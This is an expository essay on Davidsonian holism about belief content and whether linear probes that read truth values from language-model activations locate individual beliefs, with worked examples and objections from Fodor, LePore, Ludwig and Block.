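# Holism about belief content and probes that locate single propositions in neural networks

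## Beliefs, contents and probes: the basic ideas

Holism about belief content is the view in philosophy of mind that a mental state is the belief it is only because of its relations to many other beliefs, desires and intentions. In interpretability, a branch of computer science, researchers try to explain in understandable terms what a trained neural network is doing. Some now look inside language models, the networks behind chatbots, for the place where a model represents a sentence as true.

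A researcher feeds the sentence "Paris is in France" to a language model, copies some of the numbers that the network computes at one layer, and passes them to a much smaller program called a probe. From these numbers alone, the probe outputs "true", and for "Paris is in Spain" it outputs "false". A holist would deny that the researcher has found the model's belief that Paris is in France, because no single state could be that belief by itself. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued that a person has beliefs only as parts of a largely coherent system. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise him as holding that isolated "beliefs" would not be beliefs at all.

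### Proposition, attitude, content, vehicle

In an everyday example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one.

What Sydney thinks here is a proposition, which is what a sentence says. A proposition can be true or false, and a person can believe, doubt or desire it. "There is beer in the fridge" and "Im Kühlschrank ist Bier" are different sentences that express the same proposition. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are made of. Chalmers (2025) describes two common views in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. On one, a proposition is made of concepts, such as beer, fridge and being inside something. On the other, it is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which the sentence would be true.

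A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. If Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge, her flatmate hopes so, her doctor fears so, and a guest doubts it, they have four different attitudes to the same proposition. Philosophers usually sort attitudes into the belief-like and the desire-like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Attitudes* gives the common way of distinguishing them, by "direction of fit". A belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it. If the fridge turns out to be empty, Sydney's belief was mistaken, but her desire for a beer was not. Chalmers stresses that the differences between attitudes are important when the subject is a machine. Even if we establish that a system represents a proposition, we may not know whether it takes the proposition to be true, has it as a goal, or only supposes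 it for the sake of an "if ... then" inference.

The content of a belief is the proposition that makes it the belief it is. Sydney may hold her belief about the beer and her belief about the milk equally firmly, but they differ in content. The vehicle of a belief is the physical or computational state that carries the content. In Sydney's case this is presumably some state of her brain, and in a neural network it might be a pattern of numbers. Similarly, the pencil marks on a shopping list are a vehicle, and the same content could have been stored in a phone instead. A vehicle has a location, and someone can find it without knowing its content, as when they come across a note in an unknown script. Conversely, anyone who watches Sydney can tell what she believes, but practically nobody could say which state of her brain carries the belief.

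Locating a vehicle and explaining what gives it its content are therefore separate tasks. Probes are clearly relevant to the first, and holism is a thesis about the second.

### Interpretivism

Davidson's holism is part of a wider view, interpretivism, on which to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, given one's whole pattern of behaviour and attitudes. Imagine an observer who does not speak Sydney's language. He sees her get up, open the fridge and say a few words. Perhaps she wanted beer and believed there was some in the fridge. But she might have done the same if she wanted milk and believed there was milk, or if she wanted to escape a dull conversation and had no belief about what was in the fridge. Her words would settle the matter if the observer knew what they meant, but he can work that out only if he already has some idea of what she believed when she said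 them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* presents this circle as the basic problem of "radical interpretation", Davidson's name for interpreting a speaker from scratch. His solution was for the interpreter to assign provisional beliefs, desires and meanings together. To do this, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about plain matters, such as whether there is a rabbit in front of her. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. The interpreter then tests the assignments against what the speaker says and does next, and revises whichever ones cause trouble. Each test is therefore of the whole theory of the person, and the interpreter can't check the belief about the beer on its own.

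Most people would accept that as a description of how we find out what others believe. Interpretivists go further and hold that there is nothing more to having a belief than fitting such an interpretation. Representationalists, their usual opponents, hold that in the central cases a person who believes something has a representation with that content in her head, which she can retrieve for reasoning and planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. An interpretivist can say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points based on what he does and would do, but a representationalist also has to make an assumption about what is going on inside him.

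Interpretivists can look inside a system. Davidson restricted his interpreter to behaviour, but the American philosopher David Lewis did not. Lewis imagined an interpreter who is given every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to solve for Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers proposes a similar task for machines, in which the interpreter solves for a system's attitudes given the algorithm it runs, the states it is in and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Such an interpreter could use what a probe finds as one more piece of evidence about the whole system.

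### Weights and activations

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Given Herrmann and Levinstein's example prompt, "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana".

The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, always the same list for the same token. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to depend on the "New" before it. A small network then transforms each token's list separately. The model bases its prediction on the final list for the last token of the text. In work on probes, an activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text.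 In real models, this list contains thousands of numbers.

Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Paris" is the same whether the sentence continues "is in France" or "is in Spain", and it cannot mark the sentence as true or false. An activation can reflect the whole sentence only at the last token or at a full stop after it, and researchers testing whether a model treats the sentence as true commonly take their readings there.

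The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns each list into the next one. Engineers give the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly so that this token would get a higher probability next time. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training, many of them based on people's ratings of the model's answers, enable the model to hold a conversation. After training, the weights stay the same for every text the model processes. Activations, by contrast, exist only while the network is processing a particular text, and they differ from one text to another.

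There is a rough parallel in people. Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge even while she is asleep. Philosophers call this a standing or dispositional belief, and contrast it with the occurrent judgment she makes when someone asks and she thinks "yes, there's some left". Chalmers places a neural network's dispositional attitudes, if it has any, in its weights, and its occurrent ones in its activations. Researchers who ask where a model's belief that Paris is in France is located may therefore be asking about something lasting or about something that happens as the model processes a sentence. A change to the weights affects how the model processes every later text, while a change to an activation affects only the current run. Probes like the one in the opening example read activations, so they can at most detect the occurrent judgment, and any lasting belief behind it has to be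 inferred.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a weighted sum of activations. Write the activation as a list of numbers a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ. The probe has a coefficient for each of them, c₁ to cₙ, and a constant b, and it computes

score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + ... + cₙaₙ + b.

If the score is above zero the verdict is "true", and if it is below zero the verdict is "false". (The coefficients belong to the probe and are no part of the language model's own weights.)

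Herrmann and Levinstein explain the idea with an imaginary model whose activations consist of only two numbers, so each sentence can be drawn as a point on paper. In a version with invented figures, the probe's coefficients are 2 and −1 and its constant is 0. If "Paris is in France" produces the activation (3, 1), its score is 6 − 1 = 5, and the verdict is "true". If "Paris is in Spain" produces (1, 4), its score is 2 − 4 = −2, and the verdict is "false". The two coefficients define an arrow, and the score depends only on how far a point lies in the arrow's direction. A probe succeeds when true sentences lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. The arithmetic is the same for activations with thousands of numbers, although they can't be drawn this way.

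To set a linear probe's coefficients, researchers collect sentences they already know to be true or false, run each one through the language model and record the activation at a chosen layer. They adjust the coefficients until the probe's verdicts match the known answers as often as possible, then test the probe on sentences they had kept back. Since a linear probe can only multiply and add, good results on the new sentences suggest that the network had already separated true sentences from false ones and that the probe only had to find the direction along which they differ.

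Some researchers train probes for the parts of a proposition rather than for whole sentences. They might train one probe for names and another for countries, then test whether the network has bound a particular name to a particular country. From this they read off which proposition the model represents, for example that Greg lives in Italy.

A good score shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but the model might not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give an example from grammar. A probe may detect from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, yet this leaves open whether the model relies on that information when it chooses between "is" and "are". To find out, researchers remove the information about number from the activation, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the model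 now picks the wrong verb. They can test a probe for truth in a similar way, by shifting an activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's output changes as it should if the model counted the sentence as true.

### Three answers

Suppose the findings are sound, and a researcher can pick out a state that goes with "Paris is in France" and tell from it whether the model treats the sentence as true. Philosophers and researchers can draw three different conclusions about holism from this.

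One view is that findings from probes refute holism. A researcher can probe for one proposition at a time. Suppose the state she finds is the model's belief that Paris is in France. If she can identify, read and even alter that state without first working out what else the model believes or wants, then the belief seems to have its content independently of the model's other beliefs and desires, which is what holists deny.

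Another answer is that the findings rely on holism. To train the probe, the researcher needed many sentences that she could assume the model mostly got right, an assumption Herrmann and Levinstein compare to Davidson's principle of charity. She also needed her own understanding of English to say that the state concerns Paris and France. On this view, she has done what Davidson's interpreter does with better instruments, and her success cannot count against his theory because it describes her method.

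Another possible response is that the findings concern something other than belief. The located state may carry information about truth, or about some property that usually accompanies truth, but lack the connections with desire and action that make Sydney's state a belief. It could still fall under what Chalmers calls "generalized" propositional attitudes, a category that does not require a mind and is broad enough to include a thermostat's registering of the temperature. Someone who gives this response can still agree that researchers rely on holistic assumptions when they interpret their probes, but cannot also claim that the probes refute holism, because only a belief could be a counterexample to a thesis about beliefs.

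## The thesis that no belief has content alone

Which of these answers is right depends on what the holist claims. The thesis is that a state is someone's belief that p only if she also has many other attitudes with contents of their own, and that the state has the content p because of its relations to those attitudes.

Holism claims that a belief has its content because of its relations to other beliefs, not just that beliefs come in large numbers. They might do so only because any brain big enough for one belief has room for thousands. Similarly, all mammals have both a heart and kidneys, but an organ is a heart because it pumps blood, not because of its relation to the kidneys. For the holist, a belief is more like a penalty kick. A kick is a penalty only as part of a match, so someone who kicks a ball from the penalty spot of an empty pitch has not taken a penalty.

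The thesis is about the contents of beliefs, not their vehicles, so a holist can allow that a belief has a location. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson even argues that every mental event with a physical cause or effect is itself a physical event. Sydney's noticing the beer would then be an event in her body, and a neurologist might in principle find it. Davidson denies only that strict laws connect mental events, under their mental descriptions, with physical ones. But for the holist, whatever is at the belief's location would not be the belief that there is beer in the fridge if Sydney had no other attitudes.

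### Holism about evidence and about words

This thesis is distinct from a thesis about evidence held by W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher. Quine held that evidence counts for or against statements only in groups. When a prediction fails, we know that at least one of the assumptions we used to derive it is false, but not which. Davidson illustrates this with an example about length. Suppose a carpenter finds that rod A is longer than rod B, B longer than C, and C longer than A. He could give up the principle that "longer than" is transitive, but without it he can't assign lengths to anything. He could also decide that his way of comparing rods is unreliable, or that the rods are not rigid. The observation alone does not settle which assumption he should drop.

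Beliefs resemble lengths in this respect, since each attribution of a belief tests a whole theory of the person. But Davidson adds that "the content of a propositional attitude derives from its place in the pattern". This claim about content doesn't follow from the point about evidence. A detective may have only three witnesses' statements to check against one another, but the meaning of each statement doesn't depend on what the other two witnesses claim.

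Quine reached holism about meaning by tying the meaning of a sentence to the evidence that would count for it. If evidence bears only on groups of sentences, then meaning belongs to groups too. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) accepts that an observer in favourable conditions can tell what someone thinks. But he denies that this makes him a verificationist, because nobody can state which evidence would be necessary or sufficient for a given thought. He therefore needs a different argument for holism about content.

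Davidson was also a holist about language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a theory of meaning for a language such as German to state what every actual and potential sentence of that language means. The meaning of a word is then whatever it contributes to the meanings of all those sentences. One could accept this and still think that a dog can have a single isolated belief, or reject it and think that the beliefs of a creature without language depend on one another. Davidson links the two theses by arguing that only creatures with a language have thoughts. Holism about belief content does not depend on this argument, and Davidson admits that he does not know how to establish one of its steps.

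Readers disagree about how far Davidson's holism extends. In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas quotes Davidson's remark that his holism is "mainly a logical constraint", but thinks that Davidson's ideas lead to a more radical holism. The argument below depends only on the modest version.

### The argument in steps

Davidson spread his case over several essays, chiefly "Mental Events", the lecture "Thought and Talk" and "Rational Animals". Put together, it goes roughly like this:

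1. A belief is identified by its place in a pattern of other attitudes.
2. An interpreter can attribute attitudes to someone only by finding a pattern that is, by the interpreter's own standards, largely coherent and largely true.
3. Nothing beyond correct attribution fixes what a person's attitudes are about.
4. Therefore nobody has a belief unless she has many other attitudes, and these are largely coherent and largely true.

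"Identified" can mean either "recognized" or "made what it is". Police identify a burglar by his fingerprints, but the fingerprints don't make him a burglar. If Davidson had shown only that we tell beliefs apart by looking at the surrounding attitudes, a belief might still have its content independently of them. The premise that nothing beyond correct attribution fixes content rules this out, so the argument depends mostly on that premise.

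"Rational Animals" supports the claim about identity with a story from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm says that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. For a person these would be two beliefs, since she could have one without the other, and we could find out which she has by asking what else she thinks about the trees. We have no idea what would settle the question for the dog. It isn't even clear that the dog can think of the oak as a tree, which seems to require some general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn.

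Davidson's story doesn't rule out that the dog has a definite belief which English sentences express badly. But it does show that a causal link to one tree doesn't settle which of several beliefs about the tree a creature has.

A second line of support comes from failed attempts to define belief in terms of behaviour. Davidson considers how one might define, without using any mental words, a man's belief that there is life on Mars. The definition might be that he answers "Yes" on hearing "Is there life on Mars?" But his answer shows that he believes this only if he understands English, meant to make the sound, and made it in response to the question as he understood it. Each condition added to fix the definition brings in another belief or intention. Davidson concludes that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only in combination with further attitudes, "without limit".

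### Wondering whether a gun is loaded

In "Thought and Talk", published in 1975, Davidson's example is someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded. Say that she has opened a desk drawer and found it there. She believes neither that the gun is loaded nor that it isn't, which is why she is wondering. But she could hardly wonder about this without believing a good deal else, for instance:

- that guns are things people make, have barrels and fire bullets
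- that a gun may or may not have bullets in it, that someone can put them in or take them out, and that an empty gun won't fire
- that the thing in the drawer is a gun, is solid, and is the same object she saw a moment ago
- that the gun cannot be both loaded and empty

Some of these beliefs come from Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, which gives a similar list for the belief that a gun is in a desk drawer. Others are examples of the kinds of belief that Davidson thinks any thought requires: general beliefs, beliefs about particular things and logical beliefs.

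We can test the list by removing beliefs from it. If the woman has the bizarre belief that guns grow on trees, she may still be wondering whether the gun is loaded. But if she also thinks that nothing can go into a gun or come out of it, that guns are a kind of sleeping animal, and that "loaded" animals are the ones that have eaten, it would be misleading to say that she wonders whether the gun is loaded. She is wondering something about an object that is in fact a gun, though she doesn't know it.

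No single deletion marks the point where the thought changed. This fits Davidson's remark that there is "no fixed list" of things a person must believe to have the concept of a tree. The woman needs many beliefs of this sort, though perhaps no particular one. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, the best-known critics of holism, think this claim is too loose to support the conclusions holists want.

### The principle of charity

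Quine first used the principle of charity as advice for translators. If a translation makes people assert startling falsehoods, the translation is probably wrong. Davidson turned the advice into a condition on having attitudes at all. Ludwig separates two parts of the principle, which Davidson later called the principles of coherence and correspondence.

Coherence concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose we are certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she then says something that sounds like "Tahiti is west of Honolulu". Davidson says in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that we have probably misunderstood her. Beliefs are largely the beliefs they are because of their logical relations to each other, so a state that did not count against believing the opposite would not be a belief about which island is further west. This argument does not depend on evidence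 that such contradictions are rare. Interpreting someone charitably in this way also does not require kindness, since a person can interpret her enemies correctly and still think the worst of their motives.

Psychologists' findings of bad reasoning are compatible with this view, because they can identify a mistake only by assuming that the person has other attitudes that make sense. In one experiment that Ludwig discusses, people see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over as few cards as possible to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards are E and 4, since an even number behind the E or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many college students choose E and 5. To count this as a mistake, the psychologist has to assume that the students understood the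 instructions, wanted to follow them and knew that cards have two sides.

Correspondence requires that the person's beliefs about her surroundings be mostly true. Davidson's reason is that a radical interpreter cannot work out what a speaker means without knowing what she believes, or the reverse. The interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about what is in front of her.

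Ludwig objects that this shows only what such an interpreter has to assume. The assumption would be true of every speaker only if having a language required that anyone could interpret you, in any circumstances, from public evidence. Davidson argues that language is by nature a means of communication, but a language could be a means of communication even if only people who already had similar beliefs and concepts could interpret its speakers. Someone whom a demon deceives about everything around her could then reason impeccably from mostly false beliefs.

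This weakens Davidson's conclusion but does not undermine holism. The deceived woman still has many connected beliefs, and nothing in her case suggests that she could have had just one. If Ludwig is right, we should drop "largely true" from the conclusion and keep "largely coherent".

### Davidson on machines

Davidson applied the argument to computers in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not think, and he did not care what it was made of. He writes that discovering his friend Daniel Dennett was made of silicon would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers.

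Davidson thought that the computers of his day lacked the required background. He regarded talk of computers playing chess as metaphorical. To play chess, one must want to win, or at least understand what winning is, and this requires some idea of winning at other things, of rules, and of activities pursued for their own sake. A real desire to win also competes with other desires and fades after repeated defeats.

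Davidson's example for belief is an airline timetable. We can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. The computer does not know this, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson says it would be easy enough to add this information, and in principle anything else the computer might need. But until the system contains much of the basic information that people have, he would say only that various pieces of information "are represented in the system", not that the system has them.

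Davidson's distinction matters for probes because a representation that Paris is in France could meet the lower standard without being a belief. Machines no longer obviously lack breadth, since a language model can say what a flight is, where Turin is and what day follows Monday. But Davidson had two further requirements, which are harder for such a model to meet.

One of Davidson's requirements for a thinking machine is causal contact with the things it talks about. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine that could pass for a human in a typed conversation should count as thinking. Davidson objects that the interrogator sees too little. Sensible answers in good English must come from someone's knowledge, but it may be the programmer's. The interrogator also has to see how the machine's words depend on things and events he can observe. The machine therefore needs some kind of body that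 lets it respond to many of the same features of the world as he does.

The other requirement is a history of dealings with the things one's thoughts are about. Suppose a computer with a camera prints "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. If its builders installed this response and the computer has never encountered dogs before, Davidson says that it cannot mean dog by "dog". He also imagines lightning striking a rotten log and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him, which seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. He says the copy has no thoughts, because it has no such history.

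Another claim in these essays bears on attempts to read a machine's beliefs from its inner workings. Davidson argues that we might know a thinking machine's whole program and still not know what it thought. The program specifies how the machine turns some marks into others, but what the marks are about depends on their relations to the world. He compares our position to that of a man who counts sheep to fall asleep and is too drowsy to remember the words "sheep" and "goat". The man can still list the animals by number. Numbers 3, 9, 10 and 11 are goats and the other eight are sheep, but his list doesn't help him say anything about goats in general, such as that they have horns. Similarly, each mental event may have its own physical description even though no physical description picks out all and only the beliefs about Paris.

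A probe that correctly sorts sentences outside its training set does not refute this, because Davidson rules out only strict laws. In *Mental Events* he accepts that when mental events of one sort have usually gone with physical events of another, we often have good reason to expect the same again, roughly and with exceptions. A probe that gets 95 per cent of new sentences right would give us a generalisation of this kind.

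### Dennett and Lewis

Daniel Dennett, another interpretivist, holds that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict by taking the intentional stance towards it. We take this stance when we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Ludwig illustrates the advantage of this method with the example of predicting where someone's body will be at noon tomorrow. This is practically impossible to work out from physics, but easy if you know that she intends to meet you for lunch at the faculty club.

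Dennett is a holist too, because we can predict behaviour from a belief only together with desires and other beliefs. But his threshold for having beliefs is lower than Davidson's. He does not require language, and he counts simple systems as believers to a small degree. A chess computer shows the difference, since the best way to beat it is to treat it as wanting to win. Davidson's example is an observer who explains the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified if he knows no better explanation, but Davidson thinks he is wrong. The missile moves as it does because its designers had the desire, and it lacks the potential for the range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. Davidson therefore treats predictive success as a reason to attribute an attitude, but not as sufficient for having one.

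David Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karl and looks for the assignment of beliefs and desires that fits best overall, subject to a few constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does, and they must be roughly the ones we would have if we had lived his life. This principle of charity differs from Davidson's. If Karl grew up on misleading evidence, Lewis's interpreter should expect him to have reached false beliefs sensibly, whereas Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that Karl agrees with him and makes exceptions for errors he can explain.

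Davidson and Lewis also disagree about the place of language. Davidson works out beliefs and meanings together, and thinks that there are no thoughts without speech. Lewis explains the meanings of sentences in terms of the beliefs and desires of the people who use them, so on his account thought comes before language. Davidson expects several equally good interpretations to fit all the evidence, and doesn't see this as a problem. He compares them to different scales for recording temperature, which do not make temperature any less real. Lewis thought that if two substantially different interpretations of the same person both met every constraint perfectly, we must have overlooked a constraint.

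The difference between Lewis and Davidson that matters most for the debate about probes is the role of the interpreter. Lewis uses the interpreter to dramatize the question of how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, a question he would ask even if nobody could ever find out what Karl believes. He also takes beliefs to be inner states with a typical causal role, which together represent the world somewhat as a map does. A discovery about Karl's brain could therefore count directly for or against an interpretation. Davidson's interpreter relies on what people say and do.

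### Does anything besides attribution fix content?

A realist about mental representation rejects the premise that nothing beyond correct attribution fixes content. On a simple realist view, a state in Sydney's head is about beer because beer reliably causes states of that kind, and it would be about beer even if no interpreter could discover this. Her other attitudes still help us find out what she believes. Similarly, a doctor diagnoses measles from a pattern of symptoms, since a rash alone could have many causes, but measles itself is an infection with a particular virus, which a patient can have without the usual pattern.

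If belief is like measles, Davidson's argument fails at this step, because it would show that attribution is holistic but leave open whether content is. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* also questions his starting point in general, asking why the situation of someone who must interpret a complete stranger should tell us what beliefs are. Ludwig notes that real interpreters know much more than someone in that situation, because they know that the other person is a human being like themselves.

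Davidson's case of a physical copy of himself created by a lightning strike seems at first to help the realist. Someone who met the copy could attribute beliefs to it without difficulty, yet Davidson says that it has none. So a correct attribution has to fit the creature's past and what it would do in other circumstances, as well as what it is doing now, and seeming to work is not enough. But if the copy has no thoughts because it has no history, a realist will say that the history determines whether a creature has thoughts and that the interpreter merely reports the result.

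The interpretivist can fairly reply that a state's causes don't settle what it is about. The beer that causes Sydney's state is also a bottle, a brown object and something her flatmate bought. To say which of these her state is about, we have to look at what she infers from it and does because of it, and these depend on her other attitudes. Realists have proposed several theories on which causes or biological functions would settle a state's content without appeal to other attitudes, but none has won general agreement.

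The other reply concerns the concept of belief. In her introduction to Davidson's essays, Marcia Cavell considers the worry that an interpreter who relies on his own values must end up with something subjective. She writes that this would follow only if we had some other concept of what beliefs and desires are "really" like, and we don't. We did acquire another concept of measles when biologists found the virus. Suppose a neurologist finds in Sydney a state that only beer in the fridge brings about, but Sydney sincerely says there is no beer, and goes out to buy some whenever she wants one. Hardly anyone would overrule Sydney on the neurologist's word. Insisting that she believes there is beer in the fridge would be what Davidson calls "changing the subject" in *Mental Events*.

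A realist can accept that verdict. She can say that Sydney has a state with the content that there is beer in the fridge, but that the state isn't a belief because it plays no part in Sydney's reasoning and action. On this view, a state needs other attitudes to be a belief but gets its content from elsewhere. This is probably the realist's best position, and neither reply refutes it. Davidson can only press the realist to explain how the state came to be about beer in particular. The premise therefore remains an assumption of his argument, which should persuade interpretivists but need not persuade anyone else.

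But a realist can also have reasons for holism. She may think that a state has its content because of the inferences it takes part in, so a state that never led Sydney to conclude anything about drinks, bottles or fridges could not be about beer. On that view, content depends on other contentful states even without an interpreter, so refuting interpretivism would not refute holism.

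## How many other beliefs a belief needs

Davidson holds that a belief needs many others, but he doesn't say how many or which ones, so we don't know what experimental result would count against him. Suppose a researcher finds a state in a language model that seems to be the belief that Paris is in France. If holists claim only that no mind can have exactly one belief, her finding doesn't threaten their view, because the model has many other states. If they claim that nobody can believe that Paris is in France without also believing that France is a country, she can look for a model that has the first belief but not the second. If they claim that every belief affects the content of every other, then the model's belief about Paris becomes a different belief whenever the model learns something new, even about an unrelated subject. She could then test the same belief twice only if the model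 had learned nothing in between.

### Some other beliefs or particular ones

Much of the vocabulary for separating these claims comes from Fodor and LePore's book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). LePore (1996) illustrates it with simple examples in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*. A world could contain just one rock, so he calls being a rock an "atomic" property. No world could contain just one sibling, but a world could contain just two. If there is one number, there are many. The dispute is over whether a belief can exist alone, as a rock can, or needs at least one other, as a sibling does, or many others, as a number does.

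If a belief can exist without any others, as a rock can, there could be a punctate mind, which has exactly one belief and no other attitudes. Block (1996), in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, reports that Fodor insists such minds are possible. LePore, however, finds it hard to take seriously a mind that can think only that all French literary critics are holists, since anyone who thinks this presumably knows something about France and about literature.

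Someone who rejects punctate minds might have either of two claims in mind:

- Weak dependence: necessarily, anyone who believes p also believes something else.
- Strong dependence: there is a particular proposition q such that, necessarily, anyone who believes p also believes q.

The two claims differ mainly in the order of "necessarily" and "there is", and they are easy to confuse. The weak claim doesn't entail the strong one, just as "every child has a mother" doesn't entail that some woman is the mother of every child.

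For some beliefs the strong claim is plausible. A possible example from Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, is that nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that something is an animal. It is less plausible for the belief that the gun in the drawer is loaded. Imagine that a person can believe this only if she has at least two of the three beliefs below. (The rule is invented, and far too simple.)

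| | Guns fire bullets | People can load guns | An empty gun won't fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | no |
| Bob | yes | no | yes |
| Cora | no | yes | yes |

Ann thinks that even an empty gun goes off, Bob thinks that guns leave the factory with the bullets sealed inside, and Cora thinks that guns shoot darts. All three can believe that the gun is loaded, and each needs other beliefs about guns to do so. But no belief in the table is necessary for all of them, because at least one of them lacks it. Dan has only one of the three beliefs in the table, so he does not believe that the gun is loaded, even if he says he does.

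The rule requires more than weak dependence, since the other beliefs must be about guns. Weak dependence would be satisfied if Ann's only other belief were that cheese is yellow. Ludwig says that Fodor and LePore found weak dependence of little interest for this reason, and took holists to mean strong dependence. But that reading leaves out rules like the one for Ann, Bob and Cora, which require enough beliefs from a certain range but no particular belief.

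### From some to all

Fodor and LePore think that an argument of the following kind has led many philosophers to holism, though LePore admits that they had trouble finding anyone who had stated it:

1. If Smith believes p, there is something else that he must believe.
2. No principled line separates the propositions that Smith must believe in order to believe p from those that he need not believe.
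3. Therefore Smith must believe a great many other propositions.

If the opening premise expresses weak dependence, the argument fails. Smith might be like Ann, who must have two of the three beliefs but need not have any particular one. In that case no particular belief is required, and the absence of a line between required and optional beliefs gives us no reason to think that one is.

If the premise expresses strong dependence, the conclusion follows, but LePore points out that an absurd conclusion follows too. If Smith must believe one other proposition, and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, then he must believe every proposition, including that Paris is in Spain. Since nobody believes every proposition, at least one of the premises is false.

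Block thinks it is a fallacy to infer that a belief needs all other beliefs because it needs some. A bald man can have a few hairs, and no principled number of hairs marks where baldness ends, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald.

A similar argument concerns which beliefs contribute to a belief's content, rather than which ones a person must have. The obvious way to separate the beliefs that contribute from those that don't is to use the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, which is true because of what its words mean. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on how much pediatricians earn. One could then say that believing pediatricians are doctors helps make a belief about pediatricians,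 and that believing they are rich does not.

Quine argued that there is no distinction between analytic and synthetic beliefs, and Fodor and LePore suspect that he was right. They conclude that anyone who says some connected beliefs contribute to a belief's content must say they all do, and they see this as a reason to say that none do. Boghossian, in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, quotes their conclusion that if Quine is right, a state does not get its content from its role in inference. But many philosophers have become more hopeful about the distinction since Quine attacked it. Block notes that if only analytic beliefs could fix content, and there were none, holists would be no better off than anyone else.

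So Fodor and LePore have not shown that there is no line between beliefs that contribute to a word's meaning and beliefs that don't. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, grants this but thinks that people who say only some beliefs contribute still have to justify excluding the rest. They usually say that some beliefs plainly make no difference. A woman might stop thinking that bachelors are frustrated, for instance, and still mean the same by "bachelor". Yen replies that the belief about frustration might contribute to the meaning of "bachelor" even though losing it, by itself, changes nothing. In the same way, a student's final grade depends on her exams, quizzes and attendance, and different combinations can produce the same grade. If she misses a class and still gets a B, it doesn't follow that attendance didn't count.

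### The instability objection

On the most extreme form of holism, the content of each of a person's beliefs depends on the content of all the others. Ludwig, who doubts that anyone has seriously held this view, points out that it implies that two people can share a belief only if they share all their beliefs, and that nobody can acquire a new belief and keep any of her old ones.

If the content of each belief depends on all of a person's other beliefs, then when Sydney learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo, what she believes about the beer in her fridge changes too. She can't disagree with her flatmate about whether dogs make good pets, because the proposition she accepts is not the one he rejects. She can't reason her way to a new conclusion either, since adding the conclusion would alter the premises. Psychologists could no longer say that the belief that one is in immediate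 danger releases adrenalin, because frightened people would have no single belief in common. Block replies that holists can still accept more general laws, for example that someone who wants a goal and believes that an action is required for it will try to do it. Such a law covers all goals without requiring any two people to have the same one, but it doesn't explain how Sydney and her flatmate could disagree.

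Many holists answer that beliefs need only be similar. Sydney and her flatmate differ over a few details about cats, so they mean nearly the same thing by "cat", which is enough for them to agree, argue and change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) raises the objection that extreme holists can't explain this similarity by saying that the two share most of their beliefs about cats, such as that cats are mammals and make good pets, because extreme holists deny that they share any. What each means by "mammal" and "pet" will differ slightly too. Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) accepts that holists face such problems in principle, but argues that they can avoid them in practice.

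Holists could instead compare beliefs by when they would be true. Sydney's beliefs about cats are then similar to her flatmate's because most of them would be true in the same circumstances. This explains the similarity, but it relies on a second kind of content that does not depend on a person's other beliefs.

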